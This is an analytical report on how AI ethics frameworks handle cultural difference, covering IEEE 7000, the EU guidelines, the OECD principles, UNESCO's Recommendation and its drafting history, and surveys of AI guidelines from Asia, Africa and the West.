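In Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the working group, described how the standard came about. She wrote the first draft, starting from her own textbook. At some stage 154 experts took part, and 34 belonged to the working group. They volunteered and came from Europe, the Middle East, the United States, Australia and Latin America, a list that omits Africa and most of Asia. The members named in the internationally adopted text, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), include Jared Bielby, who chaired the Classical Ethics committee. IEEE reviews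 its draft standards only in English, which limits who can comment on them.

The procedure, as Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe it, runs roughly as follows:

1. The team describes the planned system and the setting in which people will use it, and brings in representatives of those whom it will affect.
2. The team and these representatives answer three questions. Which values would the system help or harm if people used it on a large scale? How would it affect users' characters in the long run? Which of the team's own principles or priorities does it affect that are important enough to preserve in society?
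3. The team sorts the answers into "core values", such as privacy, and the more specific qualities that serve or undermine them, such as informed consent. It then consults law and philosophy to fill in what people have missed.
4. Executives and representatives rank the core values, using seven criteria.
5. Engineers turn each value into a requirement, for example that laypeople can understand the information they receive before giving consent. They identify what might prevent the system from meeting it and design safeguards.

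The team records each step from a value to a product feature, so that anyone checking the product later can trace the feature back to that value.

The questions in the second step come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, the same three theories that the Classical Ethics committee wanted to supplement. Spiekermann and Winkler explain that the standard encourages a fourth question, based on the local philosophical or spiritual tradition, where a culture has an ethical orientation that goes beyond these theories. For example, a team working in a community that follows Ubuntu might ask how the system would affect the relationships through which people belong to that community.

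However, encouragement is weaker than a requirement, and someone has to judge whether a tradition goes beyond the three theories. A team might classify Confucianism as a kind of virtue ethics and so never ask about duties to parents. The introduction to the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard says that the standard requires teams to consider values relevant to the culture where they will deploy the system, but according to a note above that text, the introduction is not part of the standard.

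The ranking step also has a Western slant. One criterion is that the organisation must not use people "merely as a means to some end", a phrase from Kant. Another is that leaders can take responsibility for the priorities according to their personal maxims. Neither criterion is objectionable in itself, but a value that people raised in answer to a Confucian or Buddhist question would still have to pass a partly Kantian test.

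IEEE 7000 is better at finding values that general lists leave out. Spiekermann and Winkler compare how two voice assistants replied in 2017 when told that the user was sad. The American one said it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the Russian one said that nobody had said life was fun. The replies express compassion and toughness, neither of which appears in the usual lists of AI principles. Teams using the standard are therefore supposed to start without such a list.

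Students in Vienna compared the two starting points when they studied a system that tracked older customers in a fashion shop. Those who had read a list of principles named privacy as the main ethical issue. Others visited the shop without reading the list and talked to customers, who cared more about getting help quickly and were willing to share their location in return. Privacy would probably move back up under the ranking criteria, because the company must consider existing ethical guidelines. IEEE 7000 therefore resembles EAD's approach to norms, since people's own priorities count only within limits that others have set.

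In the best-documented application, innovation management students worked through the questions for a telemedicine start-up in Vienna. They identified 54 ways the platform could violate people's values and 63 values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that managers are less willing to change course if the method is used after a company has fixed its business purpose, as one telemedicine case showed.

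These numbers show that the method makes people think broadly, but not that the finished service was better for patients. The values came from students in one European city, so the case hardly tests whether the method works across cultures. UNICEF's Yoma platform offers limited evidence from a different setting. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* mentions an associated UNICEF project for young people in Africa that won an award in 2023. The platform's chief technology officer told Spiekermann that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. This is encouraging, but it is one manager's opinion, given to a person who helped create the standard.

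### Language models released worldwide

IEEE wrote its chapter on norms before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use. The chapter assumes that designers know which community a system will serve and can trace each norm they have built in. But a company that releases a chatbot worldwide cannot name one community it will serve. Its engineers also cannot open the model and find the rule for a particular norm, because the model learns to produce text from enormous quantities of writing and developers then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers.

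Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, reviewed more than 200 publications and concluded that no unified framework of values exists for AI agents, because cultures and uses differ too much. They propose layers, with universal values at the top, then those of countries and industries, then those of individual organisations. Each layer constrains the ones below it. This resembles how IEEE places human rights above community norms, and it has the same weakness, since someone must decide what belongs in the top layer. It also omits individuals' values, which excludes the option that worked best in the nursing home.

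Current training methods alone have not solved the problem. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 20 Chinese and Western language models. In one test, a model answers survey questions as a range of imaginary Americans or Chinese people, and the researchers compare the spread of its answers with that of real respondents. The spread matters as well as the most common answer, because a model that always accepted unannounced entry would represent only the 65% of the nursing home's residents who also accept it.

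Neither the Chinese nor the Western models performed robustly across cultures. Liu and colleagues found a persistent bias towards the United States in the Western models, and models from both regions underrepresented younger people. Making a model larger did not steadily improve the match. The comparison is limited because it focused on China and the West and included older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Newer models may do better, but the result is good evidence that a model does not learn every community's norms just by training on a lot of text.

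A simple remedy is to tell the model which culture to answer for. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tao and others, which found that this brought the answers of later models such as GPT-4o closer to those of real people in 71–81% of countries. That is a substantial gain for one line of instruction, though the other 19–29% of countries saw no improvement. The method also treats each country as a whole, so it would average the nursing home's two groups together.

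IEEE's procedure fits better if the organisation that deploys a model also carries it out, not just the company that trains it. A nursing home could interview its residents, write their norms into the model's instructions, add a gateway for the few rules the robot must never break, and test the result with people from both groups. Formal proof would rarely be possible, so the home would have to rely on scenarios and accept some uncertainty. People who use a chatbot directly have no organisation to do this for them.

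Updates would still be a problem even for a careful nursing home. IEEE wants designers to consult the community before they change a system's norms. But when a developer replaces a model, the system's behaviour may change everywhere it is used, without any local panel's approval. The home would need to repeat its tests on each new version, or keep using the old one until it has done so.

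## How do the European, OECD and UNESCO frameworks treat cultural difference?

IEEE wrote *Ethically Aligned Design* mainly for engineers and left them to find out what each community expects. Governments backed three other prominent frameworks: the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019; the OECD's AI Principles, from the same year; and the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. All three start from human rights, but only UNESCO's explains how those rights relate to local customs and religious traditions. Comparing drafts of the UNESCO text also shows which cultural disagreements governments settled and which they avoided by deleting a phrase.

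### The EU guidelines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, choosing 52 people from universities, companies and civil society after an open call. The group was independent and finished the guidelines in nine months, according to its coordinator, Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) reports more than 500 comments on the December 2018 draft. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) also mentions meetings with member states, and notes that the experts built particularly on the work of two European bodies, the Fundamental Rights Agency and an advisory group on ethics in science.

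The guidelines are voluntary. The experts base the guidelines' moral authority on EU treaties, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law, which they condense into four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. *Algorithmic accountability*, by the digital rights group Access Now, treats this basis in law as a good answer to the lack of consensus about ethics. It is a good answer within the EU, because governments there have already accepted these rights as law. A hospital in Accra has no duties under the EU's Charter, so it would need another reason to adopt the guidelines, such as the human rights treaties that Ghana has joined.

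When the experts discuss context, they mostly mean the type of system. They want organisations to adapt the guidelines to each application, since software that recommends songs raises different problems from software that recommends medical treatments. They say much less about whether the same medical software should work differently in Finland and Greece. In a passage quoted in *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), they warn that no code of ethics can replace ethical reasoning, which must stay sensitive to details that general guidelines miss. Those details could include local norms, but the experts don't say so explicitly. They also encourage companies to hire people from different cultures, which may help a team notice a problem but doesn't determine how the team should respond.

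The experts accept that their principles can conflict and that no fixed formula resolves these conflicts. They ask for accountable deliberation, but rule out trading away certain absolute rights, such as human dignity. Because this rule covers conflicts between principles, a developer could apply it to a local custom only after deciding which principle, if any, the custom expresses.

### The OECD Principles

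The OECD gathered more than 50 experts from governments, business, trade unions, civil society and universities to work out what its AI principles should say. According to the background note in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its digital policy committee then proposed a text, which the OECD Council adopted at a meeting of ministers on 22 May 2019. The OECD (2024) lists ten principles, five of which are recommendations to governments, and they are not legally binding.

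The moral basis of the OECD framework is the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Digital Watch's *OECD Council adopts AI recommendations* also lists diversity, which the OECD's own text places next to non-discrimination, equality and fairness. That placement suggests that the OECD wants to protect people from exclusion, but not that communities may apply their own moral standards. The OECD calls for safeguards that suit the context, but gives no rule for cases where local values conflict with the principles.

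Shared democratic values are a natural starting point for the OECD, whose members are mostly democracies, but a narrow one for the rest of the world. Yilma, a legal scholar who writes on African AI ethics, treats the OECD text as the archetype of a "western" framework. Yet in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, welcomed AI principles that were drawn from that text and kept its reference to democratic values. That may reflect more common ground than the label "western" implies, or it may only reflect how little an endorsement commits a government to do.

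The OECD has revised its AI principles twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, and in May 2024 it updated the principles to address generative and general-purpose AI, as *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* explains. Changes in technology prompted both revisions, and neither added a rule for cultural conflicts.

### How UNESCO wrote its Recommendation

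UNESCO's member states commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019. The following March, the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, counts six Africans among them. The experts worked online because of the pandemic and wrote a first draft in about six weeks.

A public consultation ran from June to August 2020. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 online responses, more than 500 participants in regional meetings, about 500 in citizens' workshops, and over 50,000 comments in total. CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* counts 611 workshop participants from more than 54 countries. According to India Education Diary, UNESCO's Arab offices held three sessions for people aged 15 to 24, and one official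 there linked the project to the region's own charter of science ethics.

Contributions did not follow the usual stereotypes about East and West. *AI Recommendation Regional Consultation UNESCO* (Evans, Strojin and Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2020) reported that a European meeting drew attention to the connectedness of individuals and to living in harmony with each other, the environment and future generations. Open Net Korea, in its *Comments on the first version of a draft text of a Recommendation* (2020), asked for more international human rights law on privacy. One meeting and one submission can't represent two continents, but they are a reason not to infer what a region wants from its philosophical traditions alone.

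UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes how governments then took over and negotiated the text. Forty-eight member states sent written comments, and 102 took part in the formal meetings in April and June 2021, under a chair from Kuwait. Between the two sessions, 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. UNESCO reports that all 193 member states adopted the result by acclamation that November.

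UNESCO's process was far wider than the EU's or the OECD's. However, its text was adopted by acclamation, without a recorded vote, so the adoption doesn't show how strongly each government supported it. Delegations also represent states, whose positions may differ from those of their religious minorities or Indigenous peoples.

The final text of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends that states apply it "on a voluntary basis". Russia proposed those words. Several other states thought them unnecessary, because recommendations are not binding, but accepted them.

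### How Ubuntu entered the text and "harmony" left it

UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) lists "living in harmony" as a value. It describes every human as belonging to a greater whole, which suffers when others are diminished. After the consultation, UNESCO's experts expanded this value into "living in harmony and peace", with a bond of solidarity and a search for consensus.

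When the United Kingdom asked during the negotiations where the paragraph came from, the rapporteur cited African philosophers and said that Ubuntu had inspired it. According to Yilma, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, one of the drafters, has also named Buddhism and Taoism as sources. Relational ethics therefore reached UNESCO's list of core values, whereas in *Ethically Aligned Design* it stayed in a separate chapter. But the Recommendation does not name Ubuntu, so most readers will not know of its influence.

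By the time states adopted the text, the value had become "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". UNESCO had removed the words "harmony" and "consensus" from its description and added care for others. It had also added that societies must be consistent with human rights and that AI should not undermine "freedom and autonomous decision-making". The rapporteur does not explain the change. One plausible reason is that an authority can invoke harmony to silence dissenters, and the additions guard against that. They also bring the value closer to the individualism it was supposed to balance.

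Yilma objects that UNESCO states that humans are interconnected without relating the idea to a context. This is partly right, since UNESCO does not explain how an Ubuntu-inspired design would differ from any other. But the value of interconnectedness has some practical content. Under this value, AI should not turn individuals and groups against each other, so a news feed that divided neighbours would be objectionable even if every user enjoyed it. A framework concerned only with each user's consent and privacy might allow such a feed.

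### Local customs and the precedence of human rights

Paragraph 65 of UNESCO's framework gives human rights precedence when they conflict with local values. The experts' first version asked states to ensure "awareness and respect" for cultural diversity, including local customs and religious traditions, in a way consistent with human rights. In the adopted version, states should ensure that people who develop and use AI follow human rights law while taking customs and traditions "into full consideration", with "due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Consideration is weaker than respect, because someone can consider a custom and then reject it.

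Iran and Russia wanted to delete the wording that gave human rights precedence. Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and religious traditions, so it was not simply defending local culture against universal rights. The other states kept both parts, which they regarded as a delicate compromise.

The clause gives a clear answer in some cases. Like the Declaration of Helsinki, it would not let the head of a household consent on behalf of another capable adult. It helps less when people disagree about what a right requires. An ethics committee and the villagers of northern Ghana, for example, might disagree about privacy, and giving human rights precedence would not settle what privacy requires.

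When its values and principles conflict, UNESCO asks for an assessment of the particular situation, in consultation with the people concerned. Any limit on a human right needs a legal basis and must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. These tests are familiar in human rights law and leave room for local circumstances. A court or regulator in one country may find a limit proportionate when its counterpart elsewhere would not.

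States also recorded their disagreements in the rapporteur's report when they could not change the text. Russia and Iran noted that protection for whistle-blowers had no equivalent in their legislation, and Russia noted that not every country recognises the concept of "gender diversity". Both phrases stayed in the Recommendation, and someone who reads only that text cannot tell which governments had reservations.

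### What governments deleted

Several other changes are visible only by comparing the three versions.

| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational value | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| Pluralism in the preamble | "Cultural and ethical pluralism" | "Cultural and ethical pluralism" | "Cultural pluralism" |
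| Privacy | Personal rights over data | Privacy at the "personal and collective level" | No mention of the collective level |
| Pressure towards uniformity | Not in the diversity principle | Monitor and address "any homogenizing tendency" | Sentence removed |
| Sexual orientation in the definition of dignity | Named | Named, with gender identity | Not named, but "any other grounds" added |

The last row shows how states with opposed values reached agreement. They could not agree on which grounds for discrimination to list, so they left two paragraphs open and set up a working group. The group's list names race, gender, religion, disability and several other grounds, followed by "any other grounds". It does not mention gay people, so governments that protect them can interpret the final phrase to include them, while other governments can point to the omission. The rapporteur does not identify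 which states objected to which words. The compromise kept every state in the agreement, but it did not explicitly protect a group that may need protection from local norms.

Without "ethical", the phrase "cultural and ethical pluralism" no longer clearly includes the idea that more than one morality is reasonable. A government can welcome many languages, religions and art forms without accepting that idea. Removing collective privacy matters more in practice. If an AI system infers from anonymous data that people in a certain village have a high rate of HIV, it identifies no individual, yet everyone who lives there could suffer from the stigma. The September draft had a phrase that covered this harm directly.

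The negotiations weakened some protections for groups but strengthened the one against harm. The September draft said that no human being should suffer harm from AI. The adopted text extends this to any "human community" and includes cultural harm. States also dropped the aim of "harmonizing" legal norms on AI, partly because some thought a variety of norms might be beneficial.

Many disputes had little to do with moral traditions. Iran and others pressed for the right to development, and states added a reference to the United Nations declaration on that right. Iran also wanted the text to address sanctions, which it said held back AI in sanctioned countries. Most states refused because they considered the issue outside UNESCO's mandate. A government's position on an ethics text may therefore reflect its economic or diplomatic interests more than its culture.

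### Indigenous peoples and languages

UNESCO goes further than the EU experts or the OECD in recognising Indigenous peoples. Its September 2020 paragraph on participation mentioned marginalised communities in general. In the adopted version, UNESCO also calls for respect for Indigenous peoples' "self-governance of their data". This reflects Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of these peoples to collectively govern data about their members, lands and culture.

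The promise is short, applies only "where relevant", and could conflict with others UNESCO makes. UNESCO also lets states regulate data generated in their territory, gives individuals rights over their personal data, and encourages governments to publish data openly. An Indigenous council might refuse to share its people's genetic data with a company, while one member wants to contribute anyway and the government wants a national database. Human rights would rule out some solutions, but UNESCO does not rank the council's claim against the member's or the state's.

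UNESCO's provisions on language are easier to apply. It asks states to consider using AI to preserve endangered and Indigenous languages, and to examine whether translation software and voice assistants drive people away from local dialects. It also wants AI ethics courses to be available in local languages, including Indigenous ones. Russia worried that leaving out the term "minority languages" might exclude some speakers, but the other states thought "local languages" already covered them. UNESCO also wants local and Indigenous communities to take part throughout the life of AI systems used for environmental protection.

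### Whose standards apply to an exported system?

UNESCO tells developers from countries with ethical standards for AI to follow those standards when they export to countries that may have none. It also tells them to respect the importing country's law, standards and practices.

The aim is to stop companies from testing or selling abroad what they could not sell at home. This is valuable where regulators are weak, but it also means that a country without its own AI standards receives another country's, and the countries that write standards early are often rich. If a European company's rules required it to approach each patient alone, and families in the importing country expected to take part, UNESCO would tell the company to respect both. The company would then have to rely on the principle that human rights take precedence, which may not settle the matter if the patient is happy to involve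 the family.

UNESCO seems aware that it lacks some of the answers. It asks states to promote research into whether particular ethical frameworks apply in particular cultures, and into technology that could implement those frameworks. This is more open than assuming that one set of principles will work everywhere, but it leaves others to find the answers.

### Adapting the Recommendation to a country

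UNESCO promises two tools for putting the Recommendation into practice. A readiness assessment helps a government identify how prepared its country is, considering its laws, economy, education, technology, infrastructure, society and culture. An ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system. In the September 2020 draft, UNESCO offered these tools to member states generally, but the adopted text limits the offer to "interested" states. Russia still thought the section on monitoring gave too much weight to evaluation, which it did not regard as UNESCO's job.

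A readiness assessment can help adapt the order and pace of reform to each country. A country with little data in its main languages might collect that first, while another might start by training judges. The assessment is less suited to adapting the principles themselves, because "readiness" implies that the goals are fixed and that countries differ in how close they are to meeting them. An assessor who found a local objection to individual consent could easily record it as an obstacle to implementation, when it might equally be a reason to rethink how consent is obtained.

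Impact assessments are a better way to bring in local values, because UNESCO wants them to be multicultural and pluralistic and to involve citizens. In the nursing home example, such an assessment could uncover the smaller group's objection, provided the assessors asked its members.

Yilma examined five African AI strategies published in English and found that only Benin's set out a distinctively African ethical perspective. That strategy included Ubuntu only indirectly and did not explain how to apply it to AI. UNESCO's inclusion of an Ubuntu-inspired value had therefore not led these governments to develop the idea, although some of the strategies predate the Recommendation.

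As of 2026, none of the three frameworks is binding in itself. Their main differences are as follows.

| | EU guidelines | OECD Principles | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral basis | EU fundamental rights and international human rights law | Human rights, the rule of law and democratic values | Human dignity and United Nations human rights law |
| Drafters | 52 experts chosen by the European Commission | More than 50 experts, then an OECD committee and the OECD Council | 24 experts from all UNESCO regions, then member states |
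| Treatment of culture | Sensitivity to context, mainly the type of application; diverse teams | Diversity, listed among other values | Clauses on customs, religion, languages, heritage and Indigenous data; an Ubuntu-inspired value |
| Rule for conflicts | Deliberate over conflicting principles, but never trade away absolute rights | None for conflicts with local values | Consider local customs fully, but give human rights precedence |

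## Do guidelines from different regions state different values?

Most AI principles published by governments and regional bodies outside Europe use the same words as the EU's: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. Researchers have counted such words in hundreds of documents, most of them from Europe and North America. Texts from China, Japan, India, Southeast Asia and Africa also contain aims that the EU's ethics guidelines leave out, mostly concerning economic development and national independence. Traditional values such as harmony appear less often, and drafters rarely explain what these values require.

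### The survey of 84 documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines that organisations had issued by April 2019. They labelled the relevant passages and sorted the labels about principles into eleven groups.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
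| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

No principle appeared in every document, and only five appeared in more than half. Freedom and autonomy, which critics often treat as central to Western ethics, was the seventh most common.

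The groups are broad, which makes agreement look greater than it is. "Justice and fairness" covers bias, equality, diversity, access to technology and the right to challenge a decision. Guidelines from a company that wanted more people to be able to use AI and from a regulator that wanted to stop discriminatory lending would both count among the 68. Sorting can also hide values from other traditions. None of the groups includes the word "harmony", so a document that made it a principle would have to go under another group, such as beneficence or solidarity.

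Jobin and colleagues found that documents differed over what a principle means, why it matters, whom or what it applies to, and how to carry it out. On transparency, for instance, some organizations wanted developers to publish source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations or who had invested in it. The researchers also noticed conflicts between principles. Collecting larger and more varied data may reduce bias, but it is hard to combine with giving individuals more control over their data.

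Much of the disagreement was between kinds of organisation, not between cultures. Data protection authorities tended to recommend audits, while companies preferred technical solutions. One warning about individualism came from within Europe, where the European Commission's own advisory group on ethics wrote that focusing data collection on individuals could weaken solidarity and encourage "radical individualism".

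Later writers have misdescribed the survey. In *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom describes all 84 documents as Western or Japanese, although the list includes one each from India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) names the OECD Recommendation as part of the sample, but it is not on the list, and the OECD adopted it a month after the search ended. These errors are small, but people also cite the survey as proof of a global consensus. Jobin and colleagues wrote only of an "emerging convergence" and warned that richer countries were shaping the debate.

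### Whose documents the surveys count

The United States and the United Kingdom supplied 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, and EU institutions and other member states supplied 19. Japan supplied four. None came from a national issuer in China, Africa or South America. This partly reflects how the documents were found. Jobin and colleagues searched Google using English phrases, followed links and references, and accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, which excluded any principles published only in Chinese.

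Corrêa and colleagues, based mainly in Brazil, also searched in Portuguese and Spanish and assembled 200 documents from 37 countries, but the pattern barely changed. The United States had 58 documents, China 11, Latin America seven, and Africa and India one each. The researchers doubted that the single African document reflected how much Africans were discussing AI ethics. They pointed out that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states already had data protection and privacy laws, so some of the discussion was happening through legislation, which the search did not cover.

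In *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022) measured how often AI documents mention poorer countries. They searched 463 documents from a Council of Europe collection for terms such as "developing countries", "Africa", "India" and "sustainable". A third contained none of the terms, and only 5.4% contained "Global South" or a variant of it. The share that doesn't mention poorer countries is probably higher than a third, because 49% of the documents used "sustainable" or related words, which Europeans also use about their own environment.

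Counting mentions is also a poor way to measure representation, because a European strategy that named India as a business rival would count, while a Brazilian report on Brazilian workers might not. Still, the collection was lopsided, with 149 documents from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. UNESCO was prominent among the issuers that used the terms most.

The most recent large survey, *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024) by Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, used software to analyse the full text of 436 documents, all in English. The vocabulary fell into technical, regulatory and business clusters, so the writer's profession clearly influenced the wording. Words like "transparency" and "trust" had spread so widely that they no longer distinguished one kind of document from another. The researchers drew no conclusions about regions because their sample was too biased.

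They also left out unofficial translations, and gave "harmony" as an example of a word that brings in the translator's moral assumptions. Although they were alert to this problem, they called the original term Chinese when the report they had in mind was by a Japanese government advisory board.

### Do the counts differ by region?

Guidelines from different regions state slightly different values. In Corrêa and colleagues' sample, Europe and North America shared the same five leading principles. In Asia, the principle of doing good and avoiding harm came fifth, appearing in 74% of documents, which put accountability sixth, at 70%. The sample had roughly two dozen Asian documents, so that gap is about one document. By contrast, *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) found that accountability was especially prominent in Asia, according to Gornet and colleagues' summary.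 Neither result is a good basis for saying what Asians value.

Guidelines from different regions are hard to compare because different types of organizations issued them. Across the 200 documents, governments most often called for transparency, companies for reliability, and campaign groups for fairness. Academic institutions wrote five of the 11 Chinese documents, whereas companies were the largest group of issuers in North America. Differences between Chinese and North American guidelines could therefore reflect the type of issuer rather than the region. A fair test would compare, say, Chinese and American companies in the same industry.

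The guidelines' definitions of values reveal more than counts do, but they don't divide neatly by region either. The Chinese company Tencent promises to explain decisions "when appropriate", while the international consultancy PwC wants the reasoning behind every decision exposed. But New Zealand's AI Forum defines fairness as not causing unjust harm, and the Internet Society, an international non-profit, connects it with economic opportunities for everyone. A user could be treated fairly under the New Zealand definition without gaining any economic opportunity.

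Corrêa and colleagues also contrast how China and India discuss privacy. An Indian strategy paper from 2018 argued that people need to be much more aware of data collection to consent effectively. A Chinese paper on standards from the same year mentioned that AI can obtain more information than people have agreed to share. Corrêa and colleagues take this to mean that privacy can survive without consent, but the sentence could equally be a warning.

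### Five texts from Asia and Africa

| Text | Drafters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China: Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI (2019) | Expert committee set up by the science ministry | Non-binding; separate binding rules cover generative AI |
| Japan: Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019) | Council of academics, business people and others advising the Cabinet Office | Non-binding; basis for the government's 2024 guidelines for business |
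| India: AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Expert committee for the electronics and IT ministry | Non-binding; relies mainly on existing laws |
| ASEAN: Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) | Digital officials of the member states | Voluntary; ASEAN added guidance on generative AI in 2025 |
| African Union: Continental AI Strategy (2024) | African Union Commission, with experts from the continent | Non-binding; the African Union planned to implement it from 2025 to 2030 |

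The Chinese government's 2019 principles begin with "harmony and friendliness". This heading covers harmony between people and machines, but also human well-being, respect for rights and the prevention of misuse, all of which a European developer would recognise. A month earlier, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published another set, which stressed benefit to all humankind and the need for harmony and cooperation in developing AI, according to the Bangkok Post's *Will AI be guided by Western or Asian values*. Neither text uses "harmony" mainly to mean the family duties or respect for elders that readers may associate with Confucian ethics.

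Larger differences emerged later. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called on countries to respect one another's sovereignty and laws when supplying AI, and opposed using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs. This provision protects governments from other governments, whereas the EU guidelines protect individuals, sometimes from their own government. China's binding regulation on generative AI, also from 2023, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". That requirement is probably the clearest difference in values between the Chinese and European texts, but a survey limited to ethics guidelines would miss it.

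Chinese scholars have also linked AI governance to development. In an assessment that is not official policy, Fudan University says global AI governance is entering a stage of "equal emphasis on development and security" and warns that countries in the Global South are left to accept rules passively.

Japan's council listed fair competition as a principle. It argued that a country that came to hold most of the world's AI resources should not use that position to collect data unfairly or infringe other countries' sovereignty, and it applied similar reasoning to dominant companies. The EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI include nothing comparable, although many European politicians worry about relying on American technology. Japan's concern seems to come from its position in the market and to owe little to Shinto or Buddhism.

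**India.** The committee calls its seven principles "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short teachings, but most are familiar, such as accountability and fairness. The exception is "innovation over restraint", which means that India should prefer responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal. This could affect decisions about a diagnostic tool whose accuracy is good but not fully proven. Waiting for more evidence does little harm where patients already have doctors, but may leave illnesses undetected in a district with hardly any, so two governments that care equally about patients could reasonably reach different decisions. India also put access at the centre of the AI summit it hosted in February 2026, the first in the series to take place in the Global South. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) describes the summit's aim as sharing the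 benefits of AI equitably with all of humanity.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics frameworks in SEA* (2025) lists the principles in ASEAN's guide as transparency and explainability, fairness, safety, human-centricity, privacy, accountability and robustness. These closely resemble the EU list, but the authority behind them differs. The EU's experts started from rights that all member states had already accepted. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* emphasises that the ASEAN guide is voluntary and does not replace any member state's laws. ASEAN includes democracies, one-party states and an absolute monarchy, and its governments generally avoid interfering in one another's affairs, so the shared list leaves each of them free to decide what fairness or privacy requires at home.

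The African Union's AI strategy presents AI as a means of development that Africans should own and direct. It links AI to Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term plan for the continent, and makes infrastructure, skills and African data central. Its emphasis differs from that of the EU guidelines, but the comparison is slightly unfair because a strategy is supposed to cover investment and skills, which the European Commission addresses in separate plans. It is fairer to conclude that African governments chose to discuss ethics and development together.

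Surveys can easily hide these differences. Corrêa and colleagues treat freedom, autonomy, democratic values and "technological sovereignty" as one principle. Both Japan's wish not to be dominated by a foreign power and a patient's freedom to refuse treatment would count towards it. A government could defend its national independence while restricting patients' freedom to refuse treatment, without changing the count.

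### Universal on the surface

Soraj Hongladarom and Jerd Bandasak tried to find every non-Western guideline available in English or Thai. *Non-western AI ethics guidelines* (Hongladarom, 2023) reports that the documents look universal because they use the language of Western ones, but they contain distinctive cultural elements. Many, for example, tell developers to "be ethical" without specifying what that involves.

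An instruction like this could reflect a society where people learn what is right from their upbringing and religion, so nobody needs to write it down. It could also be careless drafting. Researchers could find out which by asking developers in that country what the instruction requires. If most gave similar answers, the drafters would have been relying on a real shared morality.

Hongladarom also cites a Chinese guideline that lists harmony as a principle and a guideline from Thailand's digital economy ministry that puts the country's economic competitiveness first. He wonders how competitiveness could be an ethical principle at all, and attributes its inclusion to the dominance of economic development in Thai official language over several decades, which is a habit of government rather than an ancient tradition. Economic aims are not unique to the Thai guideline, since the first of the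 OECD's principles includes "inclusive growth", but the Thai guideline stands out for putting national competitiveness above everything else.

Hongladarom (2021), in *The Thailand national AI ethics guideline*, found a tension between Thailand's desire to join the advanced economies and its desire to keep its traditional values. He concluded that the country had not resolved this tension, and that this showed in how the guideline presents its content. One country's guideline can therefore contain competing values, and its first principle may not be the one most citizens would put first.

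Hongladarom and Bandasak argue from their survey that what looks universal in ethics comes from the desire of many cultures to live and work together, not from a moral standard above all cultures. The documents fit this explanation, but a universalist could also explain them by saying that different cultures have recognised the same moral truths, so comparing guidelines cannot settle the argument.

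### Agreement, borrowing or loose wording?

Similar lists of values might mean that people in different regions agree, that drafters copied from one another, or that the words are vague enough for anyone to accept, and all three can be true of the same document.

There is good evidence that some guidelines borrowed from elsewhere. The Thai ministry drafted its guideline with a Thai university and the local branch of an American technology company, according to Open Development Thailand's *Thailand drafts ethics guidelines for AI*. LSE's *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation* (2024) cites reports that ASEAN sent its draft to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and finds no public sign that any Chinese company received it. The G20 openly drew its principles from the OECD's.

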